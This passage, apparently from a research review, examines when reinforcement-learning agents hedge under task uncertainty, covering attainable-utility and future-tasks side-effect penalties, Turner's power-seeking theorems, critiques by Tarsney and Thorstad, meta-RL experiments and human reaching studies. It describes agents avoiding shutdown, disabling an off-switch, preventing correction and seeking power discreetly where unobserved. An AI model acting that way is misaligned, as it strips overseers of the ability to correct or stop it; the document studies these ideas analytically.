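The delayed game gives a similar formula. Turner and colleagues rewrite its solution as the mean reward minus a weighted penalty for the value the agent has lost compared with doing nothing, averaged over tasks. The weight is p/(1−p), the odds of a message at each step. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) identifies λ with these odds. The weight is 0.2 at p = 1/6 and approaches zero as p does.

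AUP only partly resembles the game, because the game rewards an agent for improving its prospects, whereas AUP penalises gains as well as losses. This is deliberate, since an agent penalised only for losses could disable its off-switch without a penalty. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game.

They instead test whether an AUP agent scores well by the game's standard. They use two gridworlds, small maps of squares where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In Options, the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner. In Damage, a person paces back and forth, and the quickest route bumps into them. Episodes last 20 steps, with γ = 0.996.

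Two agents each act for ten steps before the true reward function takes effect. One is an AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary functions, and the other is an ordinary agent that optimises only the reward for reaching the goal. Neither has any information about the true reward functions, which are 1,000 random ones, one that gives 1 at the goal and −2 for the side effect, and the negative of that one. The score is the true reward from the first ten steps plus the most true reward obtainable from the agent's position afterward. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

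| True reward function | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random, median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random, share of cases where AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The negative of that function | −2 | −20 |

At this discount rate, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 250. The AUP agent's average advantage on the random functions is about 6% of that in Options and 0.5% in Damage, where it does worse about as often as it does better. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the Damage results are different. They also point out that the large differences in the fourth row are unsurprising, because AUP was built to pass these tests.

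In the last row, the negative function rewards the side effect, which the ordinary agent has already caused. But the AUP agent loses very little, because it can still push the crate into the corner after step 10. The ordinary agent can't get the crate out again, which is why its loss in the fourth row is so large. So the AUP agent gives up 2 points on one task for an advantage of 472 on the opposite task.

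These tests support the score as a measure of side effects in two very small worlds. They don't show that task uncertainty produces hedging, because the AUP agent avoids the corner because of a penalty that its designers added. The tests also reveal the task at a fixed time, step 10, whereas the simpler theorem requires a constant chance of revelation at each step.

### The future-tasks method

Another method also scores an agent on tasks it may face after its current one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat the current task as the first of two, with no reset between them. A household robot that breaks a vase during the first task would score worse if the second task is to put flowers in it.

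At each step, the agent's current task ends with probability 1 − γ, and its new task is to reach a state picked at random from all states. The agent gets an extra reward proportional to how quickly it could reach that state, averaged over all the states that could be picked. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of their theorem for a constant p, in which each possible reward function is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere.

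The match between the future-tasks method and the theorem is only approximate. The agent in the future-tasks method knows its current reward, while the assistant in the game has only an average over possible tasks. The method also leaves the weight on future tasks open, whereas p fixes the balance in the theorem. Krakovna and colleagues use the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its current task.

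A simpler alternative to the future-tasks reward is to reward the agent for being able to return to the starting state. In one gridworld, the agent has to push a box to reach its goal, and it can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes. It loses the simpler reward either way, so it takes the shortest route and jams the box in a corner. With the future-tasks reward, the agent pushes the box to a place where it can still be moved.

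The method can also make the agent interfere with what people are doing. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. No future task can involve the dish once it is eaten, so the agent takes a longer route to its goal to move the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues correct this with a baseline of doing nothing. In a deterministic world, the agent's credit for each future task is then the smaller of its own value and the value it would have had if it had done nothing from the start. Since the person would eat the sushi anyway, the agent no longer gains by saving it. The prefix policy in the delayed game has no such limit, and preserving POWER could give it the same reason to take the dish.

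In environments where exact calculations were feasible, the method with a baseline removed the interference and all the side effects. It did less well when a small neural network estimated the values. The agent then caused 0.22 side effects per episode in the box world, compared with 1 for an agent with no extra reward, and 1.04 compared with 3 in the hardest puzzle. With the neural network, the baseline reduced interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

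*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-tasks method both use an added reward to protect the agent's own options. In the delayed game, the agent protects its options because they increase its expected return on the true task.

### When the message is partial, costly or up to the robot

The human in the game states a complete reward function, with a number for every state of the world. Real instructions are rarely that complete, and when they aren't, POWER overstates what the agent can earn after hearing them. Suppose the message at the junction names the right room only 80% of the time and no second message will come. Following it is then worth 7.2 rather than 9, and the junction is better than the dead end only if p exceeds 1/3. If the message is right less than two-thirds of the time, the robot should take the dead end for any value of p.

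The example also assumes that the message doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If answering takes up the human's time and the reward drops by 1 when the message arrives, the break-even value of p rises from 1/6 to 0.23. If the reward drops by more than 3, waiting at the junction is never worthwhile.

The most restrictive assumption is that the time of the message doesn't depend on anything the assistant does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may find it hard to reach and correct an agent that goes too far away, and that an agent may prevent a correction to keep pursuing its present objective. Neither can happen in the game. It is easy to make the message more likely in some states than others, because the equation for W(s) still works with a different p for each state. The robot may then benefit from giving up reward or options to stand where messages are more likely.

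This extension requires that the robot learn nothing about the task before the call. If the household robot's owner usually calls quickly when they want the drill, each minute without a call makes it more likely that they want the glasses. The robot's beliefs then change before the call, and the substitute problem with its single reward function no longer applies. The same happens if the robot can observe reward before the call.

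In many cases the agent will learn its task only if it asks, so p is zero for a policy that never asks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on small language-model agents trained to use software tools. Some of their test tasks didn't make clear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained versions learned to ask.

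## What changes when the policy is told its task at the start?

The household robot took the hall because it had to leave the kitchen before its owner called to say which errand to run. If the owner calls before the robot leaves, it uses the back door on drill days and the hall on glasses days, so neither errand slows down the other. A policy is likewise told its task at the first step if it has a goal input or an instruction that fits only one task.

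### The objective splits by task

A policy that receives the task as an input amounts to a bundle of rules, one for each task. Write π_k for the rule it follows on task k and D(k) for that task's share of training. The reward on drill days depends only on the drill rule, and the reward on glasses days only on the glasses rule. The highest average reward is therefore

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\sum_{k}D(k)\,V_k(\pi_k)=\sum_{k}D(k)\,\max_{\pi_k}V_k(\pi_k).$$

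Each rule appears in only one term of the sum, so the best policy overall uses the best rule for each task. The right-hand side is the sum the neighbour calculated in the kitchen example.

When the policy is told its task at the start, an action's usefulness for other tasks no longer counts in its favor. The weights D(k) also stop affecting which rule is best, as long as none is zero, because each one only multiplies its own term. The adaptive robot switches from the hall to the back door once the drill is the right object on more than 81% of days. The informed robot takes the back door on drill days whether those make up 90% of training or 5%. This suggests that we can test for hedging by keeping the current task fixed and changing how common the others are. If the best action changes, the policy was hedging against other tasks it might have faced.

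Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, prove a related result for contexts, which can change the dynamics as well as the reward. With two contexts, either a single policy is optimal in both, or there is a "conflict state" that requires a different action in each. The kitchen is a conflict state for the drill and the glasses. A policy that observes only the state has to act the same way there in both contexts, so it may be optimal in neither. A policy that also observes the context can be optimal in both.

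Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap as a policy's average shortfall from the best policy for each context. In the kitchen, the gap is 0.09 for the adaptive robot, 0.26 for the blind one and zero for the informed one. Benjamins and colleagues add that a policy can sometimes do without an explicit label because its other observations reveal the context.

If a cue narrows down the task without settling it, the objective splits by cue instead. For each cue z, the policy needs one rule π_z that does well on average over the tasks that fit z:

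$$\sum_z P(z)\,\max_{\pi_z}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_k(\pi_z)\mid z\right].$$

A robot that hears "bring me the charger" in a house with two chargers may have reason to keep both within reach, but it has no reason to do the same with the glasses.

The split also assumes that the policy can follow any rule on one task without affecting its rules on the others. A lookup table allows this, but a neural network uses the same weights for all its tasks, so changing its rule on one task may also change its rules on others.

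### Options that serve the current task

A robot that knows its task can still have good reasons to keep its options open. Suppose the owner has asked for the drill, but someone sometimes leaves it in the bedroom, and a note in the hall shows when it is there. The robot should take the hall if there is less than an 81% chance that the drill is in the garage.

That is the same break-even point as for the robot that didn't know whether to fetch the drill or the glasses, since the payoffs are the same. But a clearer instruction would make no difference here, because the robot is uncertain about the house.

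Tarsney points out that information like the note is useful even to an agent with a fixed and fully known goal. A robot that knows it must fetch the drill still needs a charged battery and still has to avoid falling down the stairs. But it no longer has any reason to give anything up to keep options that only other tasks would use.

### A flexible road that most known tasks avoid

A state can be useful on average across many tasks even though most policies that know their task don't go there. Turner and colleagues show this with a small example in an appendix to their paper on optimal policies. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

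The same figures arise when a robot must choose between two roads. The long road leads to rooms A, B and C, and the short road leads only to B and C. Each task gives each room a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the robot can stay in its chosen room indefinitely. It earns nothing on the road, and it discounts future rewards so little that the extra distance matters only when the two roads are otherwise equally good.

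Suppose first that the robot learns its task just after the fork. On the long road it can pick the best of three rooms, which is worth 3/4 on average. On the short road it can pick the better of two, which is worth 2/3 on average, so it should always take the long road.

Now suppose the robot learns its task before the fork. If B or C has the highest reward, which happens for two-thirds of tasks, it takes the short road. It takes the long road only when A has the highest reward, and even then it gains nothing from also being able to reach B and C.

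The difference is clearer if the long road has a cost c. The robot that learns its task late should take the long road as long as 3/4 − c is more than 2/3, so as long as c is below 1/12. An informed robot takes it only if room A beats both of the others by more than c. If a is the reward in room A, the chance that both other rewards are below a − c is (a − c)², so the share of tasks is

$$\int_c^1 (a-c)^2\,da=\frac{(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

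| Cost of the long road | Robot that learns its task after the fork | Informed robots that take the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | Takes the long road | 33% |
| 0.05 | Takes the long road | 29% |
| 0.1 | Takes the short road | 24% |
| 0.2 | Takes the short road | 17% |
| 0.5 | Takes the short road | 4% |

The late-informed robot chooses a road before it learns its task, so it makes the same choice on every task and switches roads all at once at c = 1/12. Informed robots give up the long, flexible road gradually, because room A is worth the cost on fewer tasks as c rises. At any cost between 1/12 and 1, they take that road more often than the late-informed robot, even though they already know their task, so a policy that often takes a flexible route may not be hedging.

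Knowing the task early is also most valuable at the break-even cost, c = 1/12. Robots told their task at the start earn 2/3 + (1 − c)⁴/12 on average, which is 0.726 at that cost. The robot told later earns 0.667 whichever road it takes.

Turner and colleagues explain such cases as a difference between the mean and the "median" of optimal value. The best reward available by the long road, minus the best available by the short one, is −c for two-thirds of tasks. For these tasks the long road offers nothing extra. For the other third, room A is better than its rivals by 1/4 on average, before the cost. The mean difference is therefore

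$$\frac13\times\frac14-c=\frac1{12}-c,$$

while the median difference is simply −c.

The robot that chooses before learning its task should compare the roads by their mean value across tasks, because a large gain on a few tasks can make up for a small loss on many. Counting how many informed robots choose each road ignores the size of these gains and losses. Each task counts once, and the short road wins by two to one. POWER depends on the mean, so it can rank a state highly even if that state is useless for most tasks.

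### A branch that most known tasks favour

The vote can also go the other way. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to rooms A, B and C, and the right branch leads only to room D. The robot can't go back after it chooses a branch. The rewards are again independent and uniform, and the branches are equally long.

Three of the four rooms are on the left, and each room is equally likely to be the best, so informed robots go left on three-quarters of tasks. This is instrumental convergence, but the robots aren't hedging, because each one knows which room is best before it moves.

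A robot that learns its task after the fork also goes left, because the best of the three rooms there is worth 3/4 on average and room D is worth only 1/2. On tasks where D is best, the informed robot goes right, while the late-informed robot goes left and misses the best room. An observer who only counts left turns will see 75% from the informed robot and 100% from the late-informed one, and could mistake both figures for a preference for keeping options open. To tell the robots apart, the observer needs to compare their behaviour on tasks where D is best.

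This result survives moderate costs. If the left branch has a cost of c, the share of informed robots that go left is

$$\frac34-c+\frac{c^4}{4}.$$

At c = 1/4, the late-informed robot is indifferent between the branches, and the share of informed robots that go left is still just over 50%. If the left branch is instead one step longer and the discount rate is γ, informed robots go left on 0.75γ of tasks, which is less than half if γ is below 2/3.

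### What do the theorems count?

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their terms, one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Room D has a copy on the left because D can be swapped with A. If the two branches lead to separate sets of final destinations and the left-hand set contains a copy of the right-hand one, going left tends to be optimal for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future.

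"Tends to" here means that, for any reward function, among all the functions made by reassigning its rewards to states, at least as many favour the left branch as favour the right. The proof pairs each function that makes D the best destination with the one made by swapping the rewards of D and A, which favours going left.

In the two-road example, the long road leads to all the rooms that the short road does. The theorem covers only where such agents end up, not which road they take. Two-thirds of them do end up in B or C, the larger group of rooms. Turner and colleagues suggest that forks with separate destinations are fairly common where actions are irreversible. They also have a theorem about actions that holds at every discount rate, but it requires symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy.

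Their best-known application is to shutdown. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent could otherwise reach many states in which it can remain, then average-reward maximisers tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possible endings within reach. Most reward functions with Pac-Man's dynamics, not just the usual score, therefore favour staying alive. The theorem gives no reason to avoid passing through an ordinary state, so a robot that may be unlikely to stay in the centre of a room forever can still walk across it.

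*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the count and extends it beyond optimal agents. In a simplified Pac-Man that can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, there are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the endings. Two make the ghost, which means death, the best ending, and four make one of the fruits best. Each assignment that favours death has two counterparts that favour survival, so the ratio is at least two to one. The same reasoning gives three to one at the fork with room D.

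Turner and Tadepalli require the decision-maker to be retargetable, meaning that a change to its inputs can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. A reward maximiser and a procedure that picks an ending at random both meet this condition, but a procedure that always chooses the ghost doesn't. They also apply the idea to training, where the reward function is the input and a trained policy is the output.

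As Turner and colleagues point out, their theorem doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward, because it counts rearranged versions of a reward function that may be fully known. But for the same reason, it doesn't show which behaviour is optimal for the actual function, and a robot whose only task is to go to room D will go there.

Thorstad's central objection to using the theorems as predictions, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them. The usual reply is that the agent could easily have had the permuted values. Thorstad answers that this depends on how the agent acquired its values, which the model leaves out. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it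 hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

He also shows that the count depends heavily on how a model divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most permutations now favour entering Dreamland. Either designers can use this kind of trick to divert agents, or sensible agents will treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, in which case the number of states was already a poor guide.

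The fork example reproduces the objection. If room D is divided into ten corners with independent rewards, informed robots go right on 10/13 of tasks, or 77%. If each task instead rewards all ten corners equally, informed robots in the same building go right on only 25%.

In multitask training, the relevant count therefore includes only the tasks the designers actually use, weighted by how often they use them. If 90% of those tasks reward room D, informed robots go right 90% of the time. Turner and colleagues accept that not every permutation is equally likely, because designers usually try to write a good reward function. But they warn that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

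### Can power predict the choice when the task is unknown?

Tarsney asks what an observer who knows neither the task nor the training distribution can still predict about an agent that knows its own goal. He treats each choice as one between sets of lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability for every final outcome. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney's agent has goals drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and zero probability that it is completely indifferent. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. In the weak grade, the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. In the strict grade, it is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and in the absolute grade, it chooses that position with probability 1. Which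 grade holds depends on what "a wider range" means.

| The more powerful position offers | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery the other offers after a renaming of outcomes, and more | Weak |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction after a renaming | Strict |

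The top row describes the two roads when they are equally long and neither carries a penalty. If room A is best, the random agent takes the flexible road, which reaches all three rooms. If B or C is best, both roads are equally good, so it takes the flexible one half the time. With independent rewards, it therefore takes the flexible road in two-thirds of tasks. Adding even a tiny penalty to that road lowers the figure to one-third. The guarantee no longer applies, because reaching B with a penalty is a different outcome from reaching B without one.

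Absolute convergence needs something closer to an all-purpose resource. Suppose a robot always ends up in one of three rooms and reaches the room it aims for 60% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two. A repair raises this to 90%. Any robot that prefers some rooms to others will want the repair, whatever its task. It would also take some risk or give something up to get it, though how much depends on its task.

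Renaming outcomes weakens the result, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. One path gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries, each with a 1/6 chance of C. One lottery gives a 1/3 chance of A and 1/2 of B, and the other gives 1/6 of A and 2/3 of B. If A and B are swapped in the second path, it offers the same lottery as the first path plus another one. But an agent that prefers A takes the first path and an agent that prefers B takes the second, so the extra lottery makes neither path more popular.

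He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power holds for every distribution his assumptions allow. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can veto any one outcome and gets one of the remaining nine at random. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

An agent that is content with nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it 0.25 rather than 0.11. Ranking the two positions by power can't predict both choices. To predict which position agents would more often prefer, an observer would have to know whether easily satisfied goals are more common than demanding ones.

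POWER ranks every state, but the ranking depends on the distribution of reward functions, and Tarsney's result shows that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. This dependence matters less to designers who label their tasks, because they know the distribution and can work out the best action on each task without measuring power.

The problem of ranking also shrinks as a position approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would do better in any other position, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to agents with a real chance of such power, and a much poorer one in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. Even near-absolute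 power may not be worth the risks and sacrifices of seeking it for an agent that already expects to do well.

### Could shared weights turn a useful step into a habit?

The informed policies discussed so far are optimal on every task, but a trained network may make errors, and those errors may be systematic. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward adjusts a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. If most training tasks call for the same early step, the network might learn to take that step in general, even though a label always identifies the task.

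A very small model shows how this could happen. Return to the fork with three rooms on the left and one on the right. There are four equally common tasks, and each gives a reward of 1 in one room and 0 elsewhere. On task k, the network's chance of going left rises with the score

$$b+w_k,$$

where all four tasks share b, and w_k belongs to task k alone. Everything starts at zero, which means a 50% chance. Training then changes each number in proportion to its effect on average reward.

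At first, tasks A, B and C each raise b by one unit and task D lowers it by one, for a net change of +2. Task D also lowers its own weight by one unit. The network's score on task D is then 2 − 1 = +1, so the network has become more likely to go left on task D, the only task whose label points to the right.

More training corrects the error. As the network gets better at tasks A, B and C, those tasks affect b less, and training on task D eventually brings that task's score below zero. But b stays positive throughout, so if the network is then given a label it has no weight for yet, it will tend to go left.

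In this model, unlike in the objective that splits by task, each task's share of training matters. Training corrects the habit less on a rare exception, so it lasts longer there. The habit may also last if going the usual way is only slightly worse, since training then has little to correct. However, real networks don't have a single number for a habit, and a network that has learned to read labels well may handle new ones correctly. The model shows only that a clear label doesn't rule out such a habit.

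In his thesis, Turner imagines something similar on a much larger scale, where agents trained on a broad range of tasks come to value staying alive and gaining resources because doing so improved their performance in training. He says the scenario is too specific to be likely in detail. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises a related concern that negative feedback meant to train power-seeking away might teach a policy to seek power discreetly or where people aren't watching closely, since gaining power often leads to outcomes that earn reward.

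There is some evidence that an agent can keep taking a step after it stops being useful. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. But this agent had one task throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a network has many clearly labeled tasks. Thorstad also argues that such mistakes become less likely as systems get more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and notes that many known examples involve very simple systems.

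The idea that shared weights produce a general habit of keeping options open is therefore still a hypothesis. Its predictions differ from those of hedging. A habit should be strongest on rare or unfamiliar tasks and weaken as training includes more tasks like D. It could also appear in a policy that has nothing more to learn about its task and so has no reason to hedge.

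## Do learners hedge when the task is hidden?

The results so far describe the best possible policy, but training may not find it. A network has to learn from reward alone that waiting is worthwhile, and it also has to learn how to use the information when it comes.

### Why training on hidden tasks favours tracking beliefs

Suppose designers train a network to control the delivery robot in the corridor without telling it which office is correct. The network has a memory that lasts for the episode, so its actions can depend on whether a message came and which office it named. Researchers call this memory-based meta-learning, or meta-reinforcement learning when the training signal is reward. Training changes the weights slowly over many episodes and produces a policy that can adapt to its current task within a single episode, while the weights stay fixed.

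The objective is still the average reward over tasks, J(π). Let h be the history of an episode so far, meaning everything the network has observed and done. The network can't treat two tasks differently while their histories are identical, so its best action depends on how likely each task is given h. Bayes' rule gives that probability as

$$P(k\mid h)\propto D(k)\prod_{i}P(o_i\mid k,h_{i-1},a_i),$$

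where h_{i−1} is the history before action a_i, and o_i is what the network observes after it, including any reward. The network's own choices don't count as evidence about the task, because it bases them on the history alone. The value of taking action a after history h is then

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_k P(k\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\;\middle|\;k,h,a\right],$$

where r is the next reward and h′ is the history one step later. The maximum comes after the new observation, so an action that leaves several choices open gets credit for the best choice under each possible observation. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q is called Bayes-optimal, and it is the best adaptive policy from the earlier examples.

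Ortega and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that the meta-learning objective is a sample-based estimate of the quantity that a Bayes-optimal policy maximises. A network that fully maximises this objective must therefore act as if it held the right beliefs, even if nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. In the corridor, it would act as if each office had a 50% chance until a message named one, and then as if that office were certain.

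Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that Bayes-optimal agents are risk-neutral, so the robot hedges by waiting in the corridor only because waiting earns more on average. To get networks that respond to risk itself, Grau-Moya and colleagues changed how training generates experience. For example, a network can become risk-seeking if another agent in its training environment anticipates its plans and helps them succeed.

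However, a network may have trouble reaching the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose that after a message it enters the named office with probability r. Waiting then earns

$$0.8r+0.2\times0.5-0.1=0.8r.$$

A new network ignores messages, so r is 0.5 and waiting earns 0.4, while going in at once earns 0.5. Training therefore favors not waiting until r rises above 0.625. But if the network stops waiting, it gets no more messages to learn from, so whether it ever learns to hedge may depend on how often it waits by chance early in training.

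*VariBASed* (2026) describes learning Bayes-optimal control as much harder than learning a single known task, because one agent must infer which problem it faces, solve many possible problems and anticipate what its exploratory actions will reveal.

### An early test on predictions and bandits

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested Ortega's argument on 14 kinds of task for which the exact Bayesian solution could be calculated. In ten, the network saw a series of random observations, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and had to predict the next one. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with a new random draw of the hidden bias or payouts.

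Ten networks were trained for each kind of task and compared with the exact Bayesian agent over 500 episodes. On prediction tasks, the comparison measured how far the networks' probabilities were from the Bayesian agent's. On bandits, it covered only the rewards, because a bandit can have several optimal policies that make different choices. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents by both measures. Separate training runs also converged on the same behaviour, although they differed early in training.

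Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether the networks stored information equivalent to a Bayesian agent's. In a bandit with win-or-lose payouts, a Bayesian agent needs to remember only how often each machine has paid out and how often it hasn't. The researchers trained a second network to translate the internal states of one agent into those of the other, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs.

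The Bayesian agents could reproduce the networks' computations very well, but the reverse wasn't always true, probably because the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, a Bayesian agent ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may not.

So networks can learn to track beliefs about a hidden task and act on them. But these tasks involve almost no commitment. A prediction doesn't affect what the network can do next, and pulling one lever uses up a turn but leaves both machines available.

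A bandit with only two turns shows the difference. Suppose each machine's chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first turn earns 0.5 on average, whichever machine the network picks. If the machine pays out, its estimated chance rises to 2/3 and the network should stay with it. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the network should switch to the other machine, which is still at 1/2. The average total is

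$$0.5+0.5\times\tfrac23+0.5\times\tfrac12\approx1.08,$$

compared with 1 for a network that can't learn. Information is worth 0.08 here, but the network gives up nothing to keep the second machine available. In longer bandits it may pay to try a machine that currently looks worse, but that is a price for information. In the corridor, the robot pays to keep both offices reachable until information arrives.

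Mikulik and colleagues also limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They note that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

### Tigers and oracles

More recent work includes tasks with a much larger penalty for a wrong choice. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard test problem called Tiger. One of two doors hides a treasure worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. The policy can open a door, or it can take a penalty of 1 to listen for the tiger and get a noisy report of where it is.

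Divided by ten, these numbers nearly match those from the corridor with a damaging wrong delivery. Opening a door loses reward on average unless it is more than 91% likely to be safe. If the reports are right 80% of the time and the tiger stays put, two matching reports raise that probability to 94%. If they are right only 70% of the time, it takes three, which raise it to 93%.

Kuo and colleagues compared two kinds of network with the Bayes-optimal policy. The first, called RL², has a memory and learns entirely from reward, as in the corridor example. The second has the same layers, but its memory learns by predicting the next observation and reward, and only the part that chooses actions learns from reward. Both came close to the Bayes-optimal return when the tiger stayed put. In a harder version, the tiger had a 90% chance of changing doors at every step, so old reports could mislead.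 When the reports were also less accurate, only the network trained to predict came close.

RL² also fell short in an "oracle bandit" with eleven levers. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which lever pays 5. For example, a payout of 0.3 means the third lever pays 5. On the first turn, pulling the eleventh lever earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random guess among the first ten, but the policy can then earn 5 on every later turn.

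RL² learned to pull the eleventh lever first, but it didn't consistently use the information this revealed, so it lost part of the benefit of that pull. The network trained on prediction learned the Bayes-optimal policy.

These results suggest that reward on hidden tasks can train a network to delay a risky choice, but reward alone may not be enough when the evidence is hard to interpret. They don't isolate the effect of hiding the task, because the main experiments have no comparison networks that are given the tiger's location. The oracle bandit also involves no lasting commitments, since every lever remains available throughout.

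### A training method that would not teach waiting

Some networks that adapt to hidden tasks have no reason to hedge, even in theory. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) trains a network on examples that pair a history with the best action for the true task. The network never sees the task, but whoever labels the examples knows it. In the corridor, a labeler who knows the office has no reason to wait, so the label would always be "enter north" or "enter south".

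Under ideal conditions, DPT does posterior sampling. It picks one task at random, weighted by each task's current probability, and takes the best action for that task. In the corridor it would enter an office at random and earn 0.5. In the kitchen it would take the back door 60% of the time and the hall 40%. If it followed the owner's call afterward, it would earn 0.55 on average, while a robot that always took the hall would earn 0.66.

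Posterior sampling works well in bandits, where a wrong guess uses up only one turn and provides information the policy can use, but it does badly when the first guess makes the alternatives unavailable.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, found that trained DPT networks don't behave like ideal posterior samplers. Reordering past turns shouldn't change a posterior sampler's action probabilities, because the order carries no information about the machines. Changing each machine's payouts shouldn't affect them either, as long as the average stays essentially the same. Chen and colleagues tested for both properties in three kinds of bandit, with 5,000 sampled environments per test, and DPT failed every test.

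They also built two variants that predict rewards as well as actions, so that each network could simulate its own future turns. A posterior sampler's action probabilities should, on average, be the same after these simulated turns as before, because its beliefs shouldn't shift in a predictable direction. One variant failed all of these tests and the other failed all but two. A redesign that made DPT ignore the order of past turns didn't remove the other failures. Yet in one kind of bandit, the second variant earned about as much reward as a true posterior sampler, so good performance doesn't show that a network updates its beliefs correctly.

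With samples this large, a test can detect very small departures from the ideal, so the rejections alone don't show how much the departures matter. The test with imagined turns also wouldn't suit a policy that hedges. A Bayes-optimal robot in the corridor waits with certainty at first and expects to enter an office with certainty a step later, so its action probabilities should change.

### The missing experiment

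A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which early actions close off later ones and the same kind of network is trained once with the task hidden and once with it shown. The closest work is on safety. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how policies adapt to unseen tasks under safety constraints, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that sees at every step how much of its cost budget remains. Spending the budget early is a little like a commitment, because it leaves less for later. But this work examines whether a policy can adapt at lower cost, not whether it keeps several tasks achievable while it is unsure which task it faces.

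Designers could test this directly in the corridor by training the same network in three versions of the task. In the first, the network's input includes the correct office. In the second, the network may receive a message if it waits. In the third, there is no message. With an 80% chance of a message and no label on the parcel, the second network should wait as long as the penalty for waiting is below 0.4. The other two should never wait. The third version matters because a network that waited there would be responding to not knowing its task, rather than to the chance of learning it.

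### People who must reach before they know

Experiments on people come closer to this design. In Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), *Hedging Your Bets*, participants had to start a reaching movement at a set moment, and on some trials the target jumped to a new place just before they moved. With very little time to react, they often reached between the old and new positions. As they had more time, the direction of the reach shifted gradually if the two positions were 45 degrees apart, but switched abruptly from one to the other if they were 135 degrees apart.

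Distance alone might explain this if the brain blends similar movements more easily. Haith and colleagues therefore kept the targets 45 degrees apart and put a virtual barrier between them. Anyone who hit the barrier heard an unpleasant noise and lost their points for that trial. Participants again switched abruptly, even though the movements to the two targets were the same as before.

Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, varied how useful a middle path was by telling people to reach slowly or quickly. The sixteen participants saw two possible targets and learned which was correct only after their hand had started moving. Slow reaches took about 0.61 seconds and fast ones about 0.33, so slow reaches left more time to change course. In the notation used for the corridor, q was a half throughout, and speed changed p,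 the chance of learning the task in time to use it.

A second experiment gave ten people much less time to look at the targets before moving. The table groups reaches by their actual speed near the start.

| Experiment | Initial speed (m/s) | Middle path succeeded | Direct reach succeeded | Middle path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20–0.30 | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
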